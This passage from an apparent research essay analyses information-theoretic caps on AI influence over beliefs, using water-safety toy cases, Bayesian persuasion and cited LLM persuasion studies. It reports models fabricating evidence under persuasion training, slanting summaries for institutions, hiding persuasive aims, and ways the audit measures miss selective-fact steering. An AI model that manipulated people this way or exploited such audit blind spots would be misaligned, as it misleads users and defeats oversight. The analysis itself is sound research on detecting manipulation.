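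Policy questions have no answer key, so researchers need another standard for judging influence on them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues before giving their opinions again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals from earlier polls. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This test can distinguish between two influences of equal size, but only because someone has first decided what counts as good influence. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that matching shifts may have different causes. For example, the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but there was no sign that the conversations did.

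### Measuring belief

These experiments rely on self-reports, and their questions don't all measure the same thing. Costello and colleagues asked people how confident they were that a claim was true, which is close to a probability. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a political statement, and agreeing with a policy is different from thinking it probable.

Even for a single event, measured influence can depend on how the question about belief is worded. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking just after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, debunking lowered belief in people's own conspiracy theories by about 7 points but did not significantly raise their trust in the official explanation. A tester could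 therefore get two different values of I(G;B) from the same conversations.

A rating of 50 might come from someone who has no idea or from someone who has weighed strong evidence on both sides. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) proposes letting people answer with a range, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain they are. People also round their answers, and *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) points out that an answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5% if the person rounds to the nearest 5%. Ratings also don't show why people hold a belief. Two people can both answer 80 when one has seen good evidence and the other has seen a fabrication.

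The influence found also depends on when it is measured. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people gave a rating after every message from the AI. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then moved partway back, which ratings taken only before and after would have missed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

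People's private beliefs can also differ from their actions. In Study 4 of the conspiracy experiments, participants drafted social media posts about their theory and said how likely they were to share them. Debunking cut the share who would post in the theory's favor by 24 percentage points. Bunking by Claude, Gemini or Grok raised it by 4 to 9 points, but none of the increases was statistically significant, even though all three models had raised belief substantially.

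Converting ratings into bits can understate or overstate the model's influence. A cap applies to the same person under different objectives, but nobody can have the same first conversation twice, so experimenters compare groups. People who start with different beliefs tend to finish with different beliefs, and this variation hides some of the model's influence on each person. Sampling error has the opposite effect. Suppose 1,092 people, as many as in Study 1, spread their answers over all 101 points of the slider, and the model's side made no difference. The simplest estimate of I(G;B) would still average about 0.07 bits, because the two groups would differ slightly by chance. Sorting the answers into ten bands would reduce this error to less than 0.01 bits, but would also hide any change of belief within a band.

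## Does conditioning on the evidence repair the measure?

Conditioning on the evidence only partly repairs the bit cap. The new measure flags a liar that the old one missed, and it does not flag the AI that the health office instructs. But it still penalizes an honest AI for telling people things that a silent one would not, and someone has to decide what counts as the evidence.

The cap now applies to the second term of the chain rule, the objective's influence once the facts are fixed:

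I(G;B|E) ≤ b.

In the water example, a tester would group the days by whether the water was safe, then compare residents' beliefs under the two objectives within each group.

### Contamination

Security researchers already use this quantity. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, consider programs that take some inputs from a trusted user and others from an untrusted attacker. Their measure of contamination is

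I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input).

They work through a program with two input bits, one trusted and one untrusted, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The program outputs the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. As with the earlier record of whether two coins match, the output reveals the untrusted bit only to someone who also knows the trusted one.

Suppose that in one run the trusted bit is 1, the untrusted bit is 0 and the output is 1. Given the trusted bit, the untrusted bit is 0 with probability 1/2 and the output is 1 with probability 1/2. If these two events were independent, they would occur together with probability 1/4. But when the trusted bit is 1, the output is 1 exactly when the untrusted bit is 0, so they occur together with probability 1/2. The logarithm of the ratio, log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/4), is 1 bit. Every other possible run also gives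 1 bit, so the average contamination is 1 bit.

This program is the report-or-invert pair in another form. The trusted bit is the state of the water, the untrusted bit determines whether the AI reports or inverts it, and the output is what the person believes. One difference that matters in practice is that Clarkson and Schneider's user supplies the trusted input and therefore knows it, while a resident asks about the water because they don't know its state. A tester who has the laboratory result can see the contamination, but the resident can't.

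Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, in *Automatically Calculating Quantitative Integrity Measures for Imperative Programs*, explain why the conditioning is necessary. If the untrusted input always happens to be a copy of the trusted one, and the program outputs the trusted one, then the output matches the untrusted input perfectly, but nobody would say that anything had corrupted it. Their derivation gives a useful identity, written here for an AI adviser:

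I(G;B|E) = I(G;E,B) − I(G;E).

(The plus sign in their theorem is a misprint.) The first term on the right is what the evidence and the belief together reveal about the objective, and the second is what the evidence reveals alone.

Chothia and colleagues also built a tool that computes contamination for small programs, and tried it on a simplified model of the Libor scandal, in which banks misreported their estimates of a lending rate. In the model, the true rate is a whole number from 1 to 4, and each of four banks estimates it to within one point. One of the banks is corrupt and secretly wants to push the rate up or down. Contamination is 0.79 bits if that bank always reports the highest or lowest possible rate, and 0.22 bits if it shifts its estimate by one point. It is 0.17 bits if the bank also holds back whenever the shift would make it stand out from the others, and zero if it reports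 honestly. The measure ranks the strategies sensibly, but a cap of 0.2 bits would still allow the most careful fraud.

### The five pairs again

| Pair | How often the person ends up believing something false | I(G;B) | I(G;B\|E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or silent | Never | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Push yes or push no | Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Report or invert | Half the time | 0 | 1 bit |
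| Instructed by the facts | Never | 1 bit | 0 |
| Same push | Half the time | 0 | 0 |

Two of the scores change, both for the better. Once the tester knows whether the water is safe, they can tell from a resident's belief whether the AI was reporting or inverting, so the score for that pair rises from 0 to 1 bit. The score for the AI that the health office instructs falls from 1 bit to 0, because the water test already reveals its objective. Residents' beliefs still match that objective but add no further information about it.

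The same-push pair stays at zero because both objectives always produce the same belief. No comparison between them could reveal a problem, however carefully the tester held the evidence fixed.

The report-or-silent case still scores 1 bit, because residents who asked the silent AI remain at 50% whatever the state of the water. Under a cap of 0.1 bits, the reporting AI may still answer only 19% of questions. The bad fix from before, having the silent AI answer at random, now reduces the score from 1 bit to 0.31 rather than to zero. So an AI that guesses still gets a better (lower) score under the new measure than one that admits it has nothing to say.

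The identity explains this pattern. When a coin toss decides the objective, the evidence carries no information about it, so I(G;E) is zero and I(G;B|E) equals I(G;E,B). That can't be smaller than I(G;B), because the evidence and the belief together carry at least as much information about the objective as the belief alone. Conditioning on the evidence can therefore raise the measured influence, by picking up influence that the plain measure missed, but it can't lower it.

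In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude steered people toward the right or wrong answer at random. Scoring answers against the key conditions on the truth, so the 0.06 bits calculated from those scores is already an estimate of I(G;B|E). People gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% when it was deceptive. These rates cover all the quiz's questions, including forecasts, and give 0.11 bits. Whether Claude stays under a cap of 0.1 bits therefore depends on which figures the tester uses.

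Human persuaders, whom the researchers paid for success, managed 85% and 35% in the same experiment, which gives 0.04 bits. Claude's higher score makes sense, since it had more influence in both directions. But greater skill at truthful persuasion alone would have raised the score. If the humans had matched Claude when arguing for right answers and been no better at arguing for wrong ones, their score would have risen to 0.06 bits.

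### When the objective follows the evidence

The zero for the AI that the health office instructs does not show that the AI would refuse to mislead residents. One AI in that position might read the water test and report the result, whatever the office tells it to do. Another might ignore the test and tell residents whatever the office wants them to believe. As long as the office is honest, both AIs say the same things and score zero. Their reports would differ only if the office wanted to hide the result.

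Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe the general problem that conditional mutual information must be zero when a cause is a copy of the variable the tester conditions on, even if the cause has a strong effect. For their alternative measure, they imagine cutting the link from the cause to its effect and feeding the effect a random value instead, drawn with the cause's usual frequencies. The strength of the link is the distance in bits between what actually happens and what would happen with the link cut.

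Cutting the link makes the obedient AI warn or reassure residents at random. Residents would then be right only half the time instead of always, which gives a strength of 1 bit. For the AI that reads the test, cutting the link changes nothing, so the strength is zero. This measure distinguishes the two AIs, which I(G;B|E) doesn't.

Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information never exceeds their measure, and that the two are equal when the cause is independent of the variable the tester conditions on. The two are therefore equal when a tester assigns objectives by tossing a coin. But that tester will sometimes tell the obedient AI to reassure people about unsafe water, which turns its case into the push-yes-or-push-no pair, with a score of 1 bit. The score of zero that made the repair look successful came from the AI and an honest health office together, so we can infer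 little from it about the AI alone.

Real data can have the same problem. On the last question in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI always argued against the participant's first answer. In the first experiment, 79% of participants switched to the AI's answer. A tester who wanted to allow for differences between people might well condition on the question and the participant's first answer. But those two facts determine which side the AI argued, so the conditional mutual information would be exactly zero even though the AI changed many participants' answers. The opening question is safer to use because the AI was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

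### Evidence available and evidence shown

For the water question, the evidence was a single fact. An AI that knows several facts can choose among them, and "the evidence" could then mean either everything the AI had available or only what it showed the person. Suppose the AI has four facts, two on each side:

- This morning's laboratory test found no bacteria.
- The treatment plant passed its last inspection.
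- A customer complained to the water company about a strange taste.
- Someone on the town's web forum complained about a strange taste.

The person starts out 50% confident that the water is safe and takes each fact at face value. Each favorable fact triples the odds that it is safe, and each unfavorable one divides them by three. Hearing all four facts leaves the person at 50%. Hearing only the two favorable facts raises the probability to 90% (odds of 9 to 1), and hearing only the two unfavorable ones lowers it to 10%.

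Three cases each give the AI two equally likely objectives. In the first, it aims either to reassure people or to alarm them, and shows only the two facts that serve that aim. In the second, it either lists all four facts or gives a useful summary. The summary leaves out the forum post because its author is the customer who had already complained to the company. In the third, it either lists all four facts or slants the account by leaving out the forum post, even though a different household wrote it.

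| Pair | Beliefs produced | Bits, given the evidence available | Bits, given the evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure or alarm | 90% or 10% | 1 | 0 |
| List or summarize | 50% or 75% | 1 | 0 |
| List or slant | 50% or 75% | 1 | 0 |

Conditioning on the evidence available flags all three pairs. It gives the summary the same score as the slanted account, since both leave out the same fact and produce the same belief. The summary gives the person a more accurate view of the water, because the second complaint was a duplicate and counting it twice would make them too worried. The slanted account makes the person too confident. To tell the two apart, we have to judge whether the missing fact mattered, and we can't do that by counting bits. The false alarms are a serious problem, because people often ask an AI for help so that they don't have to read everything.

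Conditioning on the evidence shown brings the measure to zero for all three pairs. Anyone who hears only the two favorable facts ends up at 90%, whatever the AI was trying to do. Whenever the person reacts only to the facts they are shown, I(G;B|evidence shown) is zero, so the measure doesn't capture the AI's choice of facts. The theory of Bayesian persuasion assumes that the person knows how the AI chose its facts and can allow for that choice, but this person doesn't.

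This version stops penalizing honest help. In the report-or-silent pair, the beliefs differ only because one AI shows a fact that the other withholds, so the score falls to zero. But this version can also fail to penalize lying. Suppose the reporting AI shows the resident the laboratory result, while the inverting AI makes a false claim and shows no evidence. The list of facts shown then identifies which AI the resident was talking to, so the resident's belief provides no further information about which AI it was. The report-or-invert pair therefore scores zero again, for the same reason that a copied objective does.

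A tester could report both the score given the evidence available and the score given the evidence shown. If the first is high and the second is low, the AI is probably influencing people through its choice of facts, though a lie can produce the same gap.

Wording raises a further difficulty. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of some decision and three against it. Each model summarized the same facts, given in the same order, once neutrally and once for an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more families enrolling in an insurance plan. All six facts appeared in 97% of the neutral summaries and 93% of the others. But when writing for the institution, the models tended to move favorable facts ahead of unfavorable ones, and every model worded the facts more favorably. In one case, a family's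 maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900," and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net."

Readers could notice the changes without knowing which summary was which. Among the pairs of summaries that differed most on the benchmark's measures, 56% of readers' judgments picked the institutional version as giving a better impression than the evidence warranted, compared with 14% among the pairs that differed least. Two people made all the judgments, so the percentages are rough.

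If "evidence shown" means the list of facts, conditioning on it leaves the effects of order and wording in the measure, which is better than ignoring them. But if it means the exact text, the measure is zero for any AI that influences people only through text, because they have nothing else to react to. The tester therefore has to separate evidence from presentation, treating "$8,900" as evidence and "just" as presentation. This is easy for a single word, but a comparison, an example or a warning can be partly both.

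### What an auditor would need

Estimating I(G;B|E) requires many conversations in which the AI has the same evidence but different objectives. Records of ordinary use rarely include these, because two users almost never ask about exactly the same facts.

Statisticians study this as conditional independence testing, which here means checking whether I(G;B|E) is zero. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) gives a simple solution for evidence with countably many possible values, which is to split the data by value and run an ordinary test within each group. Continuous evidence is much harder to handle. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) describes a theorem by Shah and Peters about tests that must work without further assumptions about the data. Such a test is useless if it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, because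 it will then also detect real influence at most 5% of the time.

This theorem doesn't apply if the auditor assigns the objectives at random. The impossibility depends on not knowing how the variables relate to the evidence, but an auditor who tosses a coin for each conversation knows exactly how likely each objective was. The auditor can then shuffle the objectives among conversations with the same evidence and check how often this produces a difference as large as the observed one.

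Detecting some influence is easier than measuring it in bits. With 1,092 conversations about one topic and ratings sorted into ten bands, as before, sampling error adds less than 0.01 bits to the estimate. If the auditor spreads the same conversations over 50 sets of facts, each set gets about 22, and the error grows to about 0.37 bits when ratings fall evenly across the bands. An AI whose objective had no effect would then appear to exceed a cap of 0.1 bits. An auditor with a limited budget has to choose between testing a few sets of facts with many conversations each and testing more sets with less reliable results. Testing only a few is risky because influence varies by subject. Giannouris and colleagues found almost no distortion in legal scenarios for most models, but a good deal in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance.

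Their benchmark is close to what an auditor would want, because it holds the facts fixed and changes only the instructions. But each model wrote only one summary per scenario under each instruction, so an auditor would need more summaries, as well as a record of readers' beliefs about the decision. Jones and colleagues have released complementary data, which include the question, the right answer, the full conversation, and the participant's answer and confidence before and after it, but not what else the AI knew about each question.

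The auditor also has to record which facts the AI showed. Giannouris and colleagues used a language model to match sentences to facts. The model agreed with a manual check on 98% of decisions, most of which were easy cases where the fact was absent, but it missed 11 of the 65 facts that the manual check found. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) instead changes one fact in the source document and uses a language model to measure how much less probable the summary becomes. The drop should be larger if the summary covers that fact. The user has to decide which facts are worth checking.

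Recording the evidence available is harder still. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the relevant websites that AI search tools visited with the ones they cited. The two matched almost perfectly in GPT-4o's logs, but probably only because the logs omitted pages that the model had read and not cited. An auditor who relied on those logs would mistake the evidence shown for the evidence available and conclude that the AI had left nothing out. In 24% of answers from GPT search models and 34% from Gemini models, the logs showed no visit to any relevant site. Those answers presumably drew on what the models had learned in training, which search logs don't record.

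Invented facts, like those in Giannouris and colleagues' scenarios, avoid part of this problem, since an insurance plan that doesn't exist can't have been in a model's training data. Even so, one model's output to the family included the claim that the limit on outside care kept their premiums low, which none of the six facts supported.

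## Can an AI steer a person with true evidence alone, and would bits show it?

An AI can steer people a long way without telling them anything false, by choosing which facts to look for and which to pass on. Counting bits is a poor way to detect this steering. In the best-known example from economics, a prosecutor must report everything an inquiry finds but still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

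### The prosecutor's inquiry

In the example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the example assumes a conviction.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the inquiry, but the prosecutor decides beforehand whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows all this.

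An inquiry that always reveals the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses two bins of defendants to explain how a prosecutor can get more convictions. Of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones start in the "convict" bin and the 70 innocent ones in the "acquit" bin. If the prosecutor moves 10 innocent people into the "convict" bin, anyone in it is guilty with probability 3/4, and the judge still convicts them all. The prosecutor can keep adding innocent people until the bin holds 30 of them, when the probability of guilt falls to 1/2.

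The matching inquiry points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(guilty | inquiry points to guilt) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

So with probability 0.4 the inquiry clears the defendant and the judge's belief in guilt falls to 0, and with probability 0.6 that belief rises to 0.5 and the judge convicts. Half the people convicted are innocent. The judge is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone without hearing evidence.

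The judge starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about guilt, and full disclosure removes all of it. The slanted inquiry leaves one bit of uncertainty in 60% of cases and none in the rest, or 0.60 bits on average, so it conveys only 0.28 bits. A cap of 0.5 bits on what the judge learns would therefore allow the slanted inquiry but forbid full disclosure.

| Inquiry | Defendants convicted | Judge is right | Bits about guilt |
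|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Slanted | 60% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Fair but limited | 22% | 85% | 0.28 |

The last row describes an inquiry that points to guilt for 62% of guilty defendants and 4.5% of innocent ones. It conveys as many bits as the prosecutor's slanted inquiry, but only this inquiry improves the judge's verdicts.

Lowering the cap hurts the prosecutor less than one might hope. Under a cap of 0.1 bits, an inquiry that pointed to guilt for about 70% of guilty defendants and 30% of innocent ones would still get 42% of defendants convicted, and the judge would still be right only 70% of the time. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) studies this kind of limit in general. In its example, a firm has many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and investors approve a project only if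 the probability that it is good is at least 7/8. The firm can get 57% of its projects approved with unlimited communication, and close to 52% with half a bit per project. Full disclosure would need a whole bit per project. Another option is to charge for bits instead of capping them, as in the model of Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), where a signal costs more the more uncertainty it removes. Full disclosure would then cost about three times as much as the slanted inquiry.

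These limits restrict how much the person learns about the facts, and a useful adviser should not have to obey them. The bit cap itself limits I(G;B). If the investigator is equally likely to want full disclosure or convictions, I(G;B) is 0.48 bits, and conditioning on whether the defendant was guilty doesn't change it. That would exceed a cap of 0.1 bits, but the figure doesn't show which investigator is slanting the inquiry. Two prosecutors who wanted convictions for different reasons would score zero, like the same-push pair.

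*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that the 60% figure depends on the prosecutor committing to the inquiry in advance. A prosecutor who could rewrite the findings afterwards would always report guilt, so the judge would ignore the reports. The slanted inquiry is believable because it clears 40% of defendants. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which retells the example in ordinary language, makes a similar point about a prosecutor who earns more trust when arguing for guilt by conceding clear cases of innocence. An AI that investigates in the same way in every conversation might be committed in this sense without anyone intending it.

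### Why the average belief doesn't move

The judge's belief after the slanted inquiry is 0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average, exactly where it started. This is true of any inquiry, because the overall probability of guilt is the average of the probabilities given each finding, weighted by how often each finding occurs:

P(guilty) = Σ P(finding) · P(guilty | finding).

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing a Bayesian can produce any spread of possible beliefs through some honest inquiry, as long as those beliefs average to the Bayesian's starting belief.

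A tester who measured the average shift in belief would therefore get zero for full disclosure, for the slanted inquiry and for no inquiry. Ignoring the direction of the shift doesn't help much, because the judge's belief moves by an average of 0.42 under full disclosure and 0.24 under the slanted inquiry, so the honest investigator again looks more influential.

When an average does move, either the starting beliefs were wrong or people misjudged the evidence. Both probably happened in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, where people half believed theories that were nearly all false, and believed them more after the model argued for them. Averaged with equal weight, the two sides of the first study show a shift of less than a point, which would hide both effects.

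Simulated jurors can be much more gullible than the judge. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how far they shifted the belief of a juror, played by another model. When the juror started at 10%, training one of the prosecutors raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points, leaving the juror at about 96%. If 10% had been an accurate starting point, a Bayesian juror who understood the prosecutor's methods would have stayed at 10% on average.

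### Better informed and worse off

In the forum post *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a helpful explainer does many of the same things as a clever manipulator, such as simplifying, leaving out details and emphasizing some points over others. Armstrong suggests the only difference may be whether the person ends up with a better understanding. David, whose question about defining manipulation prompted the post, replied in the comments that even this isn't enough to tell the two apart, and gave an example.

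A person has to choose between two options. They expect the first to return 1 and the second to return 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true returns are 1/2 and 2/3. Both estimates are too high but in the right order, so the person correctly picks the second option. Then someone shows them a lot of accurate data about the second option only. Their estimate for it falls to about 2/3, while their estimate for the first is still 1, so they switch to the first option and lose a quarter of their return. David argued that doing this on purpose should count as manipulation.

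If each observation is the true return plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, only four observations averaging 2/3 are needed to lower the estimate for the second option to 0.93, which changes the person's choice. They convey 1.16 bits about that option. Four observations of the first option would also convey 1.16 bits but do no harm, because they would lower its estimate to about 0.6 and the person would still choose the better option.

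Another commenter proposed choosing which facts to share by their value to the person, given the person's current beliefs and wants. David pointed out that information can never have negative value by this standard. Before seeing the data on the second option, the person would expect it to help, and only someone who knows the true returns can see that it will hurt.

### What a sceptical listener can do

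One strong reply, at least when the sender already has the evidence and is deciding what to show, is that a listener who knows what the sender wants can treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six," the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Since buyers will assume the worst, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

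Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The proof uses the same fact about averages that helped the prosecutor:

1. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would.
2. A buyer who knows the salesman's strategy can't be too optimistic on average, so the two estimates must have the same average.
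3. If one estimate is never lower than the other and their averages are equal, they must be equal in every case. The buyer therefore learns everything that matters for the purchase.

Scepticism of this kind would also change the number of bits. Suppose an AI has the laboratory result for the tap water and can show or withhold it, but can't fake it. If its objective is to reassure residents, it shows the result only when the water is safe, and if its objective is to alarm them, only when the water is unsafe. A resident who knows the AI's objective can work out the result from its silence, so I(G;B) and I(G;B|E) are both zero. A resident who doesn't know the objective learns nothing from silence and still puts the chance that the water is safe at 50%. I(G;B) is then 0.5 bits and I(G;B|E) is 1 bit, although the AI shows the same things in both cases.

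The result needs several conditions, and an AI adviser could easily break any of them.

**No lying.** Grossman assumes that anyone can check the seller's statements at no cost, and Hotz and Xiao also stress that verifying a disclosure must cost almost nothing. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained were supposed to choose from a fixed list of evidence, but when the juror was hard to persuade, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six.

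**The listener knows whether the sender is informed.** In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and in Milgrom's they can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Users usually have little idea what an AI has read. If an AI that wants to reassure people has the laboratory result only half the time, its silence could mean either that the water is unsafe or that it doesn't know. A resident who hears nothing should then put the probability that the water is safe at 1/3, even when the AI knows that it isn't.

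**The listener can take in all the evidence.** Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, and finds that the salesman may then report just the most favorable ones. The buyer knows this and allows for it, and so isn't fooled, but never learns the other facts. An AI that reads a thousand pages and writes three paragraphs puts its user in the same position.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game between senders and receivers to test whether listeners are sceptical when information is missing. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the missing information unless they got repeated feedback, and senders predicted the receivers' behavior accurately on average.

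Even a perfectly sceptical listener has no defense against a slanted inquiry. The judge knows the prosecutor's aim and the prosecutor hides nothing, but the prosecutor has already steered the judge by choosing what to find out.

A judge who is slow to change their mind can make more correct decisions than one who follows Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which people depart from the rule, including a conservative one where belief moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer. If the judge moved 80% of the way, the slanted inquiry would leave their belief in guilt at 0.46, and they would acquit. The prosecutor would have to design a more accurate inquiry, which could convict at most 55% of defendants, and the judge would be right 75% of the time instead of 70%.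 But a persuader can adapt to such habits. In the same paper, small models trained against varied simulated decision-makers shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian ones.

### Sharing only the convenient studies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model what happens when listeners ignore how the evidence was selected. They based the model on the US tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasizing research favorable to smoking. Part of the industry's strategy was to promote independent studies that suited it.

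In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. They run trials, share results with some or all of their colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out doubtful about the new treatment and update on the results of the scientists they listen to. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that favor the old treatment. All the results are genuine, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists.

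Across a wide range of settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. The propagandist is effective partly because a policy maker may hear of the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist and count it twice.

A small calculation shows how true results alone can mislead. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, the alternative hypothesis is that it works 45% of the time, and each study has ten patients. About 26% of studies will find fewer than five successes and so make the better treatment look worse. Out of forty studies, the propagandist can expect about ten to share. If each of those found four successes, a person who began 50% confident in the new treatment and saw only those ten would end up less than 2% confident. If the same person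 saw all forty, and they averaged the expected 5.5 successes, they would end up more than 99.9% confident.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that the public can be misled without fraud and that subtler methods are often more effective. Selective sharing was often more effective than even paying for new studies and publishing only the favorable ones. Similarly, the truthfulness instruction in the conspiracy experiments weakened the case for false theories but did not remove its effect.

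### Is steering by selection manipulation?

Economists often describe this kind of persuasion neutrally. Kamenica (2019) defines it as influencing behavior by providing information, as opposed to changing people's incentives or making an action easier. The listeners in this theory are rational and understand how the information was produced. On this view the judge has little to complain about, because the judge heard only true findings and did no worse than with no inquiry. Courts openly rely on each side to present its own case. Wei and colleagues also take this view in practice. Their list of 11 misaligned strategies includes false information, misrepresentation and threats, but not choosing favorable items from the true evidence, which was the prosecutor's job.

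Others would call it manipulation because of its purpose and effects. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves ask whether persuasion can work on someone who knows that the sender chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action." Weatherall and colleagues describe the propagandist's genuine data as "ultimately misinformation." And although the judge is no worse off, for every 100 defendants the inquiry leads the judge to convict 30 innocent people who would otherwise have been acquitted.

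Neither purpose nor harm alone determines whether sharing true evidence is manipulative. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can unintentionally mislead the public in much the same way as the propagandist. One of David's comments gives Mati Roy's example of telling someone something true and informative that only makes them sadder. This harms them but doesn't seem manipulative.

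The most important factor seems to be whether the person knows how the sender chose the evidence. The judge knows, so the inquiry looks more like hard bargaining than deception. The propagandist exploits the policy makers' mistaken assumption that they are seeing a fair sample, which is a misuse of good evidence and so counts as manipulation in the sense used here.

Bits don't distinguish a judge who knows the inquiry is slanted from a naive judge who thinks it always reveals the truth. When the inquiry points to guilt, the informed judge's belief in guilt goes to 50%, while the naive judge becomes certain of guilt and is wrong half the time. But replacing 50% with 100% only relabels the belief, so both judges' beliefs carry the same 0.28 bits about guilt. Their average beliefs do differ, because the naive judge's rises from 30% to 60% while the informed judge's stays at 30%.

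## Does counting only the flow from hidden goals repair it?

Counting only the influence of hidden goals stops the cap from penalizing an AI that is openly doing its job, and it gives the right result for four of the five pairs. But it can penalize an AI for admitting whose interests it serves, and it misses any influence common to all of the AI's possible goals. It also needs a list of hidden goals, which nobody has for a trained model.

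The repair splits the objective, G, into two parts. The public task, T, is what the person knows the AI is there to do, and the hidden goal, H, is any aim the person does not know of. By the chain rule,

I(G;B|E) = I(T;B|E) + I(H;B|E,T).

The new cap ignores the task's share and limits only what is left:

I(H;B|E,T) ≤ b.

A tester therefore fixes the facts and the task, varies the hidden goal, and checks whether people end up with different beliefs. This test fits the common view that a concealed purpose is a large part of what makes influence manipulative. The covertness criterion that Carroll and colleagues discuss reflects the same view.

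### Public and hidden differences

Suppose residents in the report-or-silent pair know which AI they have reached. One answers questions about water quality and the other only handles bills, so the difference is in the task. In the other four pairs, residents think they are talking to an AI that reports the water test, so any difference is in the hidden goal.

| Pair | What differs | I(G;B\|E) | I(H;B\|E,T) |
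|---|---|---|---|
| Report or silent | Public task | 1 bit | 0 |
| Push yes or push no | Hidden goal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Report or invert | Hidden goal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Instructed by the facts | Hidden goal | 0 | 0 |
| Same push | Hidden goal | 0 | 0 |

Counting only the flow from hidden goals gives the report-or-silent pair a score of zero, so the honest AI may answer every question, however low the cap. The cap still limits the push-yes-or-push-no and report-or-invert pairs, and only the same-push pair gets the wrong result.

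This success depends on which aims count as public. If residents expect both AIs to report the test but one secretly withholds it, the difference between them is hidden and the report-or-silent pair scores 1 bit again. The high score is warranted, since one AI is hiding something. But the cap applies to the pair, so a limit of 0.1 bits again restricts the honest AI to answering 19% of questions.

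However, the cap does not apply to aims that count as public. Two AIs whose known job is to argue that the water is safe, or that it is unsafe, score zero even if both of them lie and residents believe them.

People can also know more or less about an AI's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. With no further disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because at least 98% of people in every group could already tell they were talking to an AI. For a third group, the screen also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive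 aim, and support rose by only 6.3 points.

It is unclear whether the persuasive aim was public in the first group. Participants knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, but spelling out the aim and the method still halved the effect. A tester who treats the aim as public from the start counts none of the 12.6 points, while one who treats it as hidden until the instructions appear counts all 12.6 but none of the 6.3 points that remained after disclosure.

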